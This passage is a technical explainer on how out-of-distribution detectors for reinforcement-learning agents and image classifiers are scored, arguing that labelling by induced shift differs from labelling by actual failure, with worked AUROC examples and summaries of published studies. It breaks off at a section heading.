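# Testing out-of-distribution detectors on the inputs where a deployed agent fails

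## Agents, changed conditions and how detectors are usually scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that runs alongside a trained machine-learning system and raises an alarm when conditions no longer resemble those in training. Such alarms matter most for agents, which are systems that act, such as warehouse arms, walking robots and driverless cars. An alarm can trigger a fallback, a safe behaviour such as stopping or handing control to a person. To test a detector, researchers have to label when an alarm would have been correct. Most label every moment at which they had changed the conditions. A smaller group labels the episodes in which the agent did badly, and a detector that scores well against the first set of labels can score poorly against the second.

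### A policy acting in an environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, often a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A transition consists of a state, the agent's action and the state that follows. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the total reward the agent collects.

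The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of Σ γᵏ r(sₖ, aₖ), where r(sₖ, aₖ) is the reward at step k. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once the policy performs well enough, engineers hold it fixed and deploy it.

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper to pick up a box from a table and carry it to a target. The state is 25 numbers that describe the position and motion of the gripper and the box, plus the location of the target. An action is four numbers that move the gripper. The reward is −1 for every step on which the box is not at the target and 0 otherwise, so a return close to zero is good. After 3 million training steps, the arm delivered the box in 99 of 100 episodes. They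 then made the box twice as large in each dimension, or 20 times heavier, and ran the same policy again.

The policy's output does not show that the new box is unusual. A policy is a function that turns any 25 numbers into four, whether or not similar numbers appeared in training, and the box's weight is not among the 25. Haider and colleagues describe such systems as failing silently. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes humanoid robots whose policies look robust in simulation and then "confidently enter" unfamiliar states on real hardware.

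The reward is often missing after deployment, which rules out the obvious remedy of watching the return. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that computing the reward may require human supervision or costly external monitoring. They also note that an agent's own actions can make its situation more unfamiliar. In their example, a vehicle drives into a shelf that someone has moved, and products fall off and block its path, which never happened in training.

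### What a detector takes in and puts out

A detector reads the record of an episode step by step and gives each step a score. A higher score means the step looks less like training. Its designers fit it beforehand to normal episodes, which the fixed policy produced under training conditions. It needs no access to the simulator and no examples of the changes it is supposed to catch.

One family of detectors measures distance from the training states. Haider and colleagues scored each new state by its straight-line distance to stored states from 100 normal episodes. A box near the edge of the table, where no box was placed in training, gets a high score. A common variant is the Mahalanobis distance, (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training states. Dividing by the covariance makes a two-centimetre deviation count more in a coordinate that varies little.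 Neither version can detect a heavy box in an ordinary place.

Prediction error is better suited to that case. The designers train a second network, a dynamics model, to predict the next state from the current state and action. The score is the gap between the prediction and what happened. If the arm pulls upward and the model predicts that the box will rise, the error is large when the box stays on the table. The best-known detector of this type is PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes it as several networks that each draw several guesses ŝ at the next state s′, with the score being the smallest value of ‖s′ − ŝ‖² among all the guesses. Taking the smallest keeps ordinary randomness from looking like a fault. Some changes are too slow to show up in a single step, so *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and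 Fern, 2021) also used predictions 10 and 20 steps ahead. These helped with a sensor that drifts gradually.

A third family uses disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same job from different random starting points. The networks should give similar outputs where training data were plentiful but may differ elsewhere, so the spread of their outputs can serve as the score. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) used the spread of Q-values, the networks' estimates of the reward each action will lead to. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model that planned a robot's tasks sometimes called for Pick(table), a skill the robot had never practised. The variance of the Q-values was about ten times larger on such requests than on familiar ones such as Pick(box).

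Disagreement has a weakness that prediction error does not, because the score does not depend on what happens next. If five networks all predict that the heavy box will rise and it stays put, their disagreement is still zero. Munn and colleagues similarly point out that ensembles can miss a change when the policy remains confidently wrong.

### Setting the threshold from normal data

A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Designers usually have to choose the threshold without examples of changed conditions, since the detector is meant to catch changes that nobody foresaw. They run the policy for more normal episodes, which they don't use to fit the detector, and set the threshold near the top of the resulting scores. Haider and colleagues set it at the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of normal steps raise an alarm.

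At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, about 40% of normal 50-step episodes would contain at least one false alarm if the steps were independent. The figure is lower in practice because successive scores tend to move together. Even so, false alarms add up over an episode, which is one reason to calibrate on whole episodes instead. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, accumulated the scores over time and chose the threshold that 1% of normal episodes would cross.

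Conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating such thresholds, guarantees a limit on false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the scores within each normal episode, takes each episode's highest smoothed score, and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those highest scores. The share of normal episodes that raise an alarm is then at most α. The guarantee holds only if later normal episodes are statistically interchangeable with the calibration episodes, and the paper acknowledges that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour can all break that condition.

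All these methods control false alarms only. How many changed episodes the detector will catch at a given threshold remains unknown until someone runs it on changed episodes. (The thresholds in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* are an exception, since the researchers chose them with a set of invalid requests in hand.)

### AUROC, FPR95, precision and recall

Suppose a detector gives five normal episodes scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and gives five episodes with a heavy box scores of 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The heavy-box episodes are labeled positive, meaning that the detector should raise an alarm, and the normal ones are labeled negative.

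AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. For example, five positives and five negatives make 25 pairs. If the positive scores higher in 22 of them, the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

FPR95 is the share of negatives that raise an alarm when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the positives. With five positives, the detector has to catch all of them, so the threshold is just under 4. The normal episodes with scores of 5 and 7 then raise alarms, so FPR95 is 2/5 = 0.40. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random gets about 0.95.

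Precision and recall are calculated at a single threshold. At a threshold of 6.5, the detector raises four alarms, on the scores 7, 8, 9 and 10. Recall is the share of positives it catches, here 3/5 = 0.60. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 3/4 = 0.75.

Precision also depends on how common the positives are. If there are 500 normal episodes with the same spread of scores, and still only five heavy boxes, the same threshold produces 100 false alarms and three correct ones. Precision falls to about 3%, while recall, AUROC and FPR95 do not change. Test sets often contain equal numbers of normal and changed steps, but a robot in service may work normally for months, so precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to what an operator would experience. Average precision, a common summary of precision over all levels of recall, has the same limitation.

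Nasvytis and colleagues note that AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank inputs but provides no rule for when to raise an alarm. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues found that PEDM had the highest average AUROC of eight detectors, 0.874, but was the slowest to respond. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 because its threshold was the highest score it had produced on held-out normal data.

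### The usual benchmark recipe

Most published tests of detectors for reinforcement learning agents follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Train a policy under normal conditions until it does the task well.
2. Freeze the policy.
3. Record normal episodes, fit the detector to some of them and use others to set the threshold.
4. Change the environment, the sensors or the actuators, and record what the same policy does.
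5. Mark every step under changed conditions as positive and every normal step as negative.
6. Compute AUROC, often with FPR95 or average precision beside it.

The marks in step 5 are shift labels, which record that the researchers changed something. In their first evaluation, Haider and colleagues recorded 100 episodes under each of five changes, including the large box and the heavy box, and labelled every step of those episodes as OOD. Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 normal episodes per environment and 1,000 for each kind of change, which they switched on at a random moment partway through the episode. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the change begins a third of the way into a 500-step episode, and every step from then on is labelled positive.

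This procedure doesn't require anyone to check whether the policy failed. The arm delivered the heavy box in 82 of 100 episodes, but shift labels mark every step of those 82 deliveries as positive. A detector therefore scores worse if it raises no alarm during a successful delivery, and better if it raises one that would have interrupted the delivery. Sometimes the change could not have caused the policy to fail. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses post-hoc injection for five of its nine kinds of anomaly, which means the researchers let the policy finish under normal conditions and then alter the recording.

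More careful experimental design has not removed the problem. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten policies per environment and froze them all before fitting any detector. For each policy they kept four separate sets of normal episodes, so that fitting, calibration and testing never shared data. They also fixed the severity setting of each change before looking at any detector's results. But they chose these settings by how far a change alters the data, for instance the average gap between altered and normal states, rather than by how much return the policy loses.

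There are partial exceptions. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro identified the altered environments where the trained policy fails and tested their detectors on those. Danesh and Fern checked performance for nearly the opposite reason, to exclude changes that make the policy crash almost at once, because they considered a crash trivial to detect.

### What "out of distribution" means for an agent

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a picture of something not on the list is a fairly clear case of OOD input. Agents have no such list. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) report that earlier studies had not agreed on a definition of OOD input, and in 2026 Munn and colleagues still called the field's terminology and evaluation fragmented.

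Under one definition, a state is OOD if the agent encountered it too rarely in training. This can happen even when the world hasn't changed, because the agent never explored that region. Prashant and colleagues instead call a transition OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. Others consider the whole environment. Müller and colleagues ask whether the agent is acting in a familiar or an unfamiliar context, and Nasvytis and colleagues divide changes into sensory ones, which alter only what the agent observes, and semantic ones, which alter how the environment responds. A hailstorm causes both kinds of change for a self-driving car, since ice blurs the cameras and makes the road slippery.

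The choice of definition affects which steps are labeled positive. While the arm is still reaching for the heavy box, every state and transition is ordinary, and only the environment differs. Those steps are positive under the environment definition. Under the transition definition, the positives begin when the arm tries to lift the box, and under the state definition, perhaps only once the box has slipped somewhere unusual. Benchmarks that label whole episodes in effect use the environment definition, so some of the misses they count are steps that no detector could tell from normal ones. The labels may therefore be part of the reason a detector's AUROC falls short of 1.

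None of these definitions includes how well the policy performs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), which introduced PEDM, opens with the stricter requirement that an agent should raise an alert in situations it has never seen before and does not know how to handle. Scoring a detector against shift labels tests whether it flags new situations, but not whether it picks out the ones the agent cannot handle.

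## Why shift and failure are different targets

Shift labels and failure labels agree on every episode only if the policy fails in every shifted episode and in no normal one. Haider and colleagues' arm failed in 1 of 100 normal episodes and still delivered the heavy box in 82 of 100. How much the disagreement matters depends on how disruptive an alarm is and how often the policy succeeds under the changes in the test.

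### The four cases

Conditions are either normal or changed, and the policy either succeeds or fails, which makes four cases.

| Conditions | Outcome without an alarm | Shift label | Failure label | Effect of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Success | Negative | Negative | Interrupts a good run |
| Normal | Failure | Negative | Positive | Can prevent a failure |
| Changed | Success | Positive | Negative | Interrupts a good run |
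| Changed | Failure | Positive | Positive | Can prevent a failure |

The shift and failure labels differ in the two middle rows, where the failure label matches whether the alarm helps the operator. The table applies only if the alarm comes early enough, such as before the arm drops the box, and the fallback works.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the two kinds of mistake in terms from dependability engineering. A missed failure reduces safety, while a needless alarm reduces availability, the system's readiness to do its job.

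Suppose that stopping an episode causes a loss of c, a failure causes a loss of L, and the fallback always prevents the failure. If the policy would fail with probability p, an alarm prevents an average loss of pL and causes a loss of c, so it is worthwhile whenever p is greater than c/L. Stopping 100 heavy-box episodes, of which 18 would have failed, causes a loss of 100c and prevents a loss of 18L. This is worthwhile if a dropped box is 50 times as bad as a stop, but not if it is only three times as bad. The box's weight affects this decision only because it raised p from about 1% to 18%.

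### What AUROC on shift labels adds up to

Let h be the fraction of changed episodes that the policy handled. AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative, and under shift labels the positive is a handled episode with probability h and a failed one with probability 1 − h. The draw of the negative does not depend on which it is, so the probability that the positive scores higher splits into two parts:

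AUROC(shift labels) = h × AUROC(handled against normal) + (1 − h) × AUROC(failed against normal)

The identity is exact when ties count as half a win throughout, and it holds for single steps as well as whole episodes. Suppose the policy handles 80% of the changed episodes, and two detectors perform as follows.

| Detector | Handled against normal | Failed against normal | AUROC on shift labels |
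|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.63 |

A scores much higher than B on the benchmark, but B is much better at telling failures from normal operation and rarely flags the episodes the agent handled. B is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants to stop the arm before it drops something.

The ranking depends on h. Detector A leads by 0.40 on handled episodes and trails by 0.25 on failed ones, so it ranks higher overall when 0.40h exceeds 0.25(1 − h), which means h above about 0.38. The agent usually handles more episodes when the changes are milder, so researchers can unintentionally decide which detector wins when they choose how strong to make the changes.

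A perfect failure detector would do even worse than B on this benchmark. It would score every failed episode above every normal one, but it would score handled episodes the same as normal ones. Its AUROC would be 1 on failed episodes and 0.5 on handled ones, which combine to 1 − h/2, or 0.60.

FPR95 has a similar limitation. It is measured at the threshold where the detector flags 95% of the changed episodes, but the 5% it misses could all be failures. If 20% of the changed episodes fail, the detector could miss a quarter of the failures.

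In the identity, failures under normal conditions are still negatives, so catching them counts against the detector. The identity also doesn't compare failed episodes with handled ones, which matters once handled episodes are also negatives. A's scores suggest that it would often rank a handled episode above a failed one, though the numbers above are not enough to prove it.

### Out-of-model-scope detection

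Image classification is convenient for testing the argument because each image has a correct label against which the model's output can be checked. Guérin and colleagues test it most directly. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor outputs 0 for every input inside the scope and 1 for every input outside it. They call the task of imitating this monitor out-of-model-scope detection.

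The scope is specific to one model. If engineers retrain the network, it will get different images wrong, so the detector should flag different images. The shift labels would not change, since they depend only on the task and the training data. Guérin and colleagues stress that the two terms describe ways of evaluating a detector rather than kinds of detector. Researchers can score the same detector, fitted to the same training data, in both ways.

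They regard OOD detection as a proxy for detecting failures, based on the belief that a neural network works on inputs like its training data and fails on all others. Their brightness test shows that the proxy is imprecise. Their classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, was right on 93.7% of the original test images. When they multiplied the brightness by 2, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then to 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at 4. Anyone who builds a shift-labelled test from these images has to choose the factor at which they become OOD. If that factor were 2, the labels would call for an alarm on every image at that brightness, even though the classifier gets about four in five of them right.

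Other researchers keep the term "out of distribution" (OOD) but change its meaning. They use a model-specific definition, in which an image is in distribution if the model classifies it correctly and OOD otherwise. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, attribute this approach to several recent papers, including Averly and Chao's *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). This definition marks the same inputs as out-of-model-scope detection does. Because "OOD detection" can now refer to detecting either shift or failure, a reader has to check how each paper assigned its labels before comparing results.

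### A perfect shift detector still misses errors

To test how good the proxy is, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three image sets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained classes the model had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. With two network architectures, this gave 54 test scenarios.

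They then asked how many of the classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. The test set already labels each image as OOD or not, so they used those labels as the detector's output.

The proxy should work best on new classes, because a classifier cannot be right about a class it doesn't know. Every alarm the perfect OOD detector raised there was correct, but it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the 18 new-class scenarios (median recall below 0.93). Recall was lower for altered and adversarial images. Precision was lower too, because the network still classified many of those images correctly.

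The missed errors were ordinary test images that the classifier got wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 800 errors on 10,000 normal images. If we add 10,000 images of unknown classes, it makes 10,000 more errors. A perfect OOD detector then catches 10,000 of the 10,800 errors, or about 93%. If we add only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 900 errors, or about 11%. Test sets with many OOD images therefore make OOD detection look better at catching errors than it would be in a system that mostly sees normal inputs.

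Guérin and colleagues also ran pairwise statistical tests on six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, and the results differed between error labels and shift labels. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the network's internal features for the training images and rejects anything outside them, clearly had the highest recall under error labels but not under shift labels. The benefit of ReAct, a technique that clips unusually large internal values, was also clearest under error labels. For most of the monitors, the researchers used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, which an engineer could not know in advance.

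The change of target also affects how to fit a detector. One of the study's networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images belong in the normal data if the goal is to recognise the training distribution, but if the goal is to catch errors, including them makes the monitor treat some failures as normal. Leaving such images out raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, with average precision unchanged at 0.68. The gain is small but has no downside, and anyone who fits a detector to a policy's normal episodes can do the same.

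### A plain baseline does well on errors

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reached a similar position from a wider survey of the field. They point out that four research communities all say they want to catch a classifier's errors but test their methods separately. Besides OOD detection, these are misclassification detection, selective classification (in which a model may decline to answer) and uncertainty quantification. They describe three pitfalls and derive a requirement from each:

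1. The communities use different metrics and baselines, so methods with the same purpose never compete. Evaluation needs one score that works for every method and includes any effect the method has on the classifier itself.
2. Tests cover only a small part of what makes classifiers fail. OOD detection studies test almost exclusively on new classes, and the other communities mostly on unchanged data. Evaluation needs a varied set of changes.
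3. OOD detection studies give failures as their motivation and then score methods on an outlier label that has nothing to do with the classifier. If there is a classifier whose errors matter, its errors should provide the labels.

Some methods retrain the classifier, which changes the errors they have to detect. Such a method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, as long as the added errors were easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues found a milder case in ConfidNet, a method that trains an extra network to estimate confidence. It ranked errors better than a dropout-based baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate, so the baseline let fewer errors through overall. Most tests on agents avoid this problem because they freeze the policy before fitting any detector, so every detector is tested on the same failures.

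For their own experiments, they used six image collections, including wildlife photographs and medical images, and several kinds of change: image corruptions at five strengths, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. They scored each method by the classifier's error rate on the images it kept, averaged over all rejection thresholds.

None of the more elaborate methods beat a simple baseline across the whole range. The baseline uses a classifier's largest softmax probability as its confidence. The softmax function turns the classifier's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities that sum to 1. This confidence score, or a version averaged over several dropout runs, was best or close to best on unchanged data and on every kind of change except new classes.

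Testing detectors only on new classes can be misleading. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance did better than the softmax baseline on images from TinyImageNet, whose classes the network had not learned (0.222 against 0.255, where lower is better). It did much worse on images of unfamiliar subtypes of known classes (0.158 against 0.070). A researcher who tested only on TinyImageNet would have chosen the method that let through more than twice as many errors on the subtypes.

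Some earlier comparisons may also have underrated the baseline because of rounding. A confident network produces many probabilities so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, which erases their order. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the baseline's AUROC for detecting errors from about 0.86 to 0.95.

### A ranking reversal on real detectors

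If the newer detectors don't beat the baseline on errors, they must be responding to something else. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried to find out what. Most test sets of new classes also differ from the training images in source or style, so they built a cleaner set from the same pool of images as ImageNet-1K, a standard training set of 1,000 classes. After removing ambiguous cases by hand, they had 31,807 images in 637 new classes. They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks.

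They separate semantic shift, where the classes are new, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different. (Nasvytis and colleagues use "semantic" in a different sense.) The modern detectors reacted more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. In one test, a detector had to score photographs of unknown classes as more abnormal than ImageNet-R images, which show known classes in unfamiliar styles. ViM, a newer detector that combines the network's internal features with its outputs, had an AUROC of 0.36, so it usually got the order wrong. The softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.48, close to chance.

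Yang and colleagues tested ViM on a photograph of an ostrich that the network recognised with nearly 100% confidence. ViM scored the photograph as more normal than 99% of the new-class images. When they zoomed in slightly, the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM scored the photograph as more normal than only 62% of the new-class images. Under the failure label, neither version calls for an alarm, because the network classified both correctly.

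They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a sound detector should perform at chance. Instead, the detectors consistently scored blurred images as abnormal and noisy images as normal. Their scores therefore partly reflect the image and the architecture rather than anything the network has learned.

In the study, two detectors also switched rank when the labels changed from OOD to failure. With ImageNet-1K as the normal data and the new classes as OOD, Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit instead of the largest softmax probability, had an average AUROC of 0.805, against 0.798 for the softmax baseline. With failure labels on the same images, the baseline led by 0.869 to 0.841.

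This comes from failures under normal conditions. The only other row where the labels disagree is handled shifts, and h is zero when every changed image belongs to an unknown class. Yang and colleagues found that both detectors ranked the new-class images almost identically. Max-Logit gained its lead by giving more normal-looking scores to ordinary ImageNet images that the network had misclassified. This improves the result under shift labels, because those images are negatives, but it makes the detector worse at catching errors.

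### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

The classifier studies measure whether each alarm was right. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also measured how much the alarms reduced availability. Their task, finding the runway in an image from an approaching aircraft, is closer to deployment. They trained a neural network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

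They compared three monitors. A domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the approach engineers designed the system for. An OOD monitor measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects extreme values. A model-scope monitor examines the network's internal features and rejects those outside the range seen in correct detections. The network failed on 20.2% of the test images. The table gives the first three results as percentages of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

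| Monitor | Failures caught | Failures missed | Good images rejected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time, so the OOD monitor was barely better than chance at picking out failures. The model-scope monitor caught almost as many failures and rejected fewer than half as many good images. All three together caught nearly half of the failures but also wrongly rejected almost a third of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

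The results were different on corrupted images. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these failures, but only because it rejected every image. The model-scope monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. That monitor depends on the network's internal features, which the noise also corrupts. Under the heaviest fog, the network was correct on about 71% of images. The OOD monitor caught nearly all the failures but needlessly rejected two-thirds of all images.

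A detector built to look for errors can be worse at finding them than one built to look for unusual inputs. Scoring detectors by failure shows which design works under which conditions, without favouring either in advance. Here, Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor as a first filter and the model-scope monitor on the inputs that remain.

### When the change itself is the target

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) treat whether an input comes from a different distribution as a question in its own right, not as a proxy for another. They object that popular detectors test for other things, such as model uncertainty or unusual internal features.

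In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance on the network's features gave an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. The opposite mistake can occur when an ordinary ImageNet photograph contains several objects, which makes the network uncertain even though the photograph comes from the training distribution. Li and colleagues count an alarm on such a photograph as an error, but the alarm might be correct in a system designed to catch wrong answers.

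Detecting shift is the right goal when someone wants to learn about the world rather than about the model's next output. Yang and colleagues give the example of finding new kinds of object in order to collect data and extend a classifier. A hospital may likewise want to know that a new scanner is in use, even if a diagnostic model handles its images well, so that staff can check the model before a harder case arrives. For these uses, shift labels are correct, and flagging a shifted input is a true positive even if the model handles that input correctly. Jaeger and colleagues accept outlier labels in a related case, anomaly detection where there is no classifier to fail.

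The argument does not extend to deciding when to interrupt a working system. Li and colleagues say that for mild changes, such as noisy images, many users would prefer a model that still works to one that raises an alarm. Detecting changed inputs and handling them well can also conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar images, it got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%.

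Another defence is that some correct answers should not be trusted. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign, using images with marks such as ink. They argue that a detector should flag an image if a change hides or distorts the features that a diagnosis depends on, even if the network classifies it correctly, because the correct answer is then a coincidence.

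A weakness of failure labels is that a lucky guess counts as a success. Suppose ink completely covers a lesion, half of such lesions are malignant, and the network guesses. It will be right about half the time. If a detector flags all of these images, about half of its flags will be counted as false alarms, even though none of the network's answers were reliable.

Yet Anthony and colleagues' measurements give little support to shift labels as a substitute, because how easily a detector found a mark was a poor guide to how much harm the mark did. Purple ink reduced the network's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis method detected the ink. This figure is rough because the set has only four colours, two of them with 22 images each. Detection did depend on how closely a mark resembled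 the lesion, with most methods finding reddish marks more easily than marks in other colours.

The argument from coincidence applies best to single predictions with few possible answers. It is weaker for a robot that has to complete a long series of movements, because the robot is unlikely to do so by guessing. Testers can also run a policy many times under the same perturbation setting. A robot may deliver a heavy box once by luck, but not 95 times out of 100. Guérin and colleagues mention a similar definition, which counts a set of images as OOD if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a limit the user chooses. The label then applies to a condition instead of a single outcome, so an alarm under a damaging condition no longer counts as false just because the policy got lucky once.

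Safety engineers also want an alarm when conditions change because their test evidence no longer applies. Suppose a policy completes 300 normal test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1% or more, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing this, so the engineers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but only under conditions like those in the test. Under new conditions the failure rate is unknown, and if a failure would be very damaging, stopping can be sensible even though the policy might have succeeded.

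Dario and colleagues apply this reasoning in their domain monitor. Aviation regulators ask developers to specify the operating conditions for which they designed a system. The network might still find the runway in images taken outside those conditions, but Dario and colleagues hold that it should not receive them. Such a monitor can often be a set of explicit rules about position, speed or weather, which engineers can verify more easily than a learned detector.

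This argument applies to certified systems and untested conditions. It gives less support for using shift labels in a benchmark, because researchers can score a detector only on changes they have run, and by then they know how often the policy succeeded under each one.

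## What counts as failure for an agent that acts over time

A classifier fails on an image when its answer differs from the correct label, but an agent's actions have no correct labels. Haider and colleagues note that usually nobody knows the right output for a given state, and that a whole sequence of states may matter rather than the current one. A robot arm can carry a box across a table along many paths. A poor grip at step 12 may cause a drop at step 30, or the policy may correct it at step 15. Researchers therefore have to label an agent's failures by outcome and decide which outcomes to judge.

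### Four criteria for failure

One option is to count an episode as a failure if its return falls below a limit g*. Simulators compute the return anyway, so this takes no extra work, but it ignores anything the reward leaves out. Haider and colleagues' arm loses a point for each step the box is off target. With g* = −20, an episode counts as a failure if the arm delivers the box at step 25, but not if it drops the box, picks it up again and delivers it at step 18, because the reward has no penalty for dropping.

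Another criterion is whether the agent completed the task. Completion is easy to compare across policies with different rewards, but the answer can depend on where the task ends. A robot could finish one instruction and leave the scene in a state that makes it fail the next. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) tests robot policies by changing the scene while the robot is carrying out an instruction. It also measures success on the next instruction, counting only cases where the policy completed the affected one both with and without the change.

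A safety event is something that must not happen, whether or not the task gets done. Haider and colleagues count one in any episode where the box falls to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. If the arm lifts a heavy box to 15 cm, drops it, picks it up again and delivers it at step 40, the episode is a task success that contains a safety event. In their experiment, 30 of the 100 heavy-box episodes contained a safety event but only 18 missed the target, so at least 12 successful deliveries included one. An arm can also fail the task without a safety event, for example by never getting hold of the box.

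The fourth criterion applies to a perturbation setting c rather than to an episode:

D(c) = J(policy, normal) − J(policy, c)

Here J is the policy's average return, and a setting is damaging if D(c) exceeds a stated limit. An average evens out lucky and unlucky episodes, but it can also hide changes in opposite directions. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) runs 14 robot policies on 8,000 matched pairs of cases, where each pair has one case with a change and one without. It reports the difference in success rate and, separately, the share of successes that turn into failures. If a policy's successes fall from 80 in 100 to 70, the change may have caused 10 new failures, or 25 new failures and 15 new successes.

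The definition of failure should fit what the detector's alarm does. If the alarm stops a robot, safety events such as falls are a sensible target, because stopping can prevent them. Low return caused by slowness is a poor target, because stopping delays the robot further.

### A worse policy or a harder task

A large D(c) does not show that the policy coped badly. The changed task may be harder for any policy. To separate the two, researchers can train another policy under setting c and compare it with the frozen one:

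D(c) = [J(policy, normal) − J(retrained, c)] + [J(retrained, c) − J(policy, c)]

The left bracket estimates how much harder the task has become, and the right bracket estimates how much the frozen policy loses by not adapting. Haider and colleagues' arm averaged a return of about −7 normally and −19 with the heavy box. If a policy retrained on heavy boxes averaged −15, then 8 of the 12 lost points would come from the harder task and 4 from the frozen policy's failure to adapt. This split depends on how well the second policy is trained, since a poorly trained one makes the task look harder than it is.

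An experiment in Greenberg and Mannor (2020), *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, is an extreme case. The agent controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose reward includes a penalty for using its motors. When Greenberg and Mannor raised that penalty, the return fell, although the physics had not changed and the agent, whose policy was fixed, should have run the same way.

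In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) come close to the comparison with a retrained policy. They trained a policy for a simulated four-legged robot, then fine-tuned it in stages on wider ranges of body mass. Its return in the changed target environment rose with each stage, so at least part of the original policy's poor performance was avoidable. It is unclear how much, because the later policies had also had more training.

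For an operator who wants to avoid dropped boxes, an alarm is correct whether the agent drops a box because its policy has not adapted or because the box is too heavy for its motors. The cause matters afterwards, because retraining can fix only the first problem.

### Suboptimal does not mean failed

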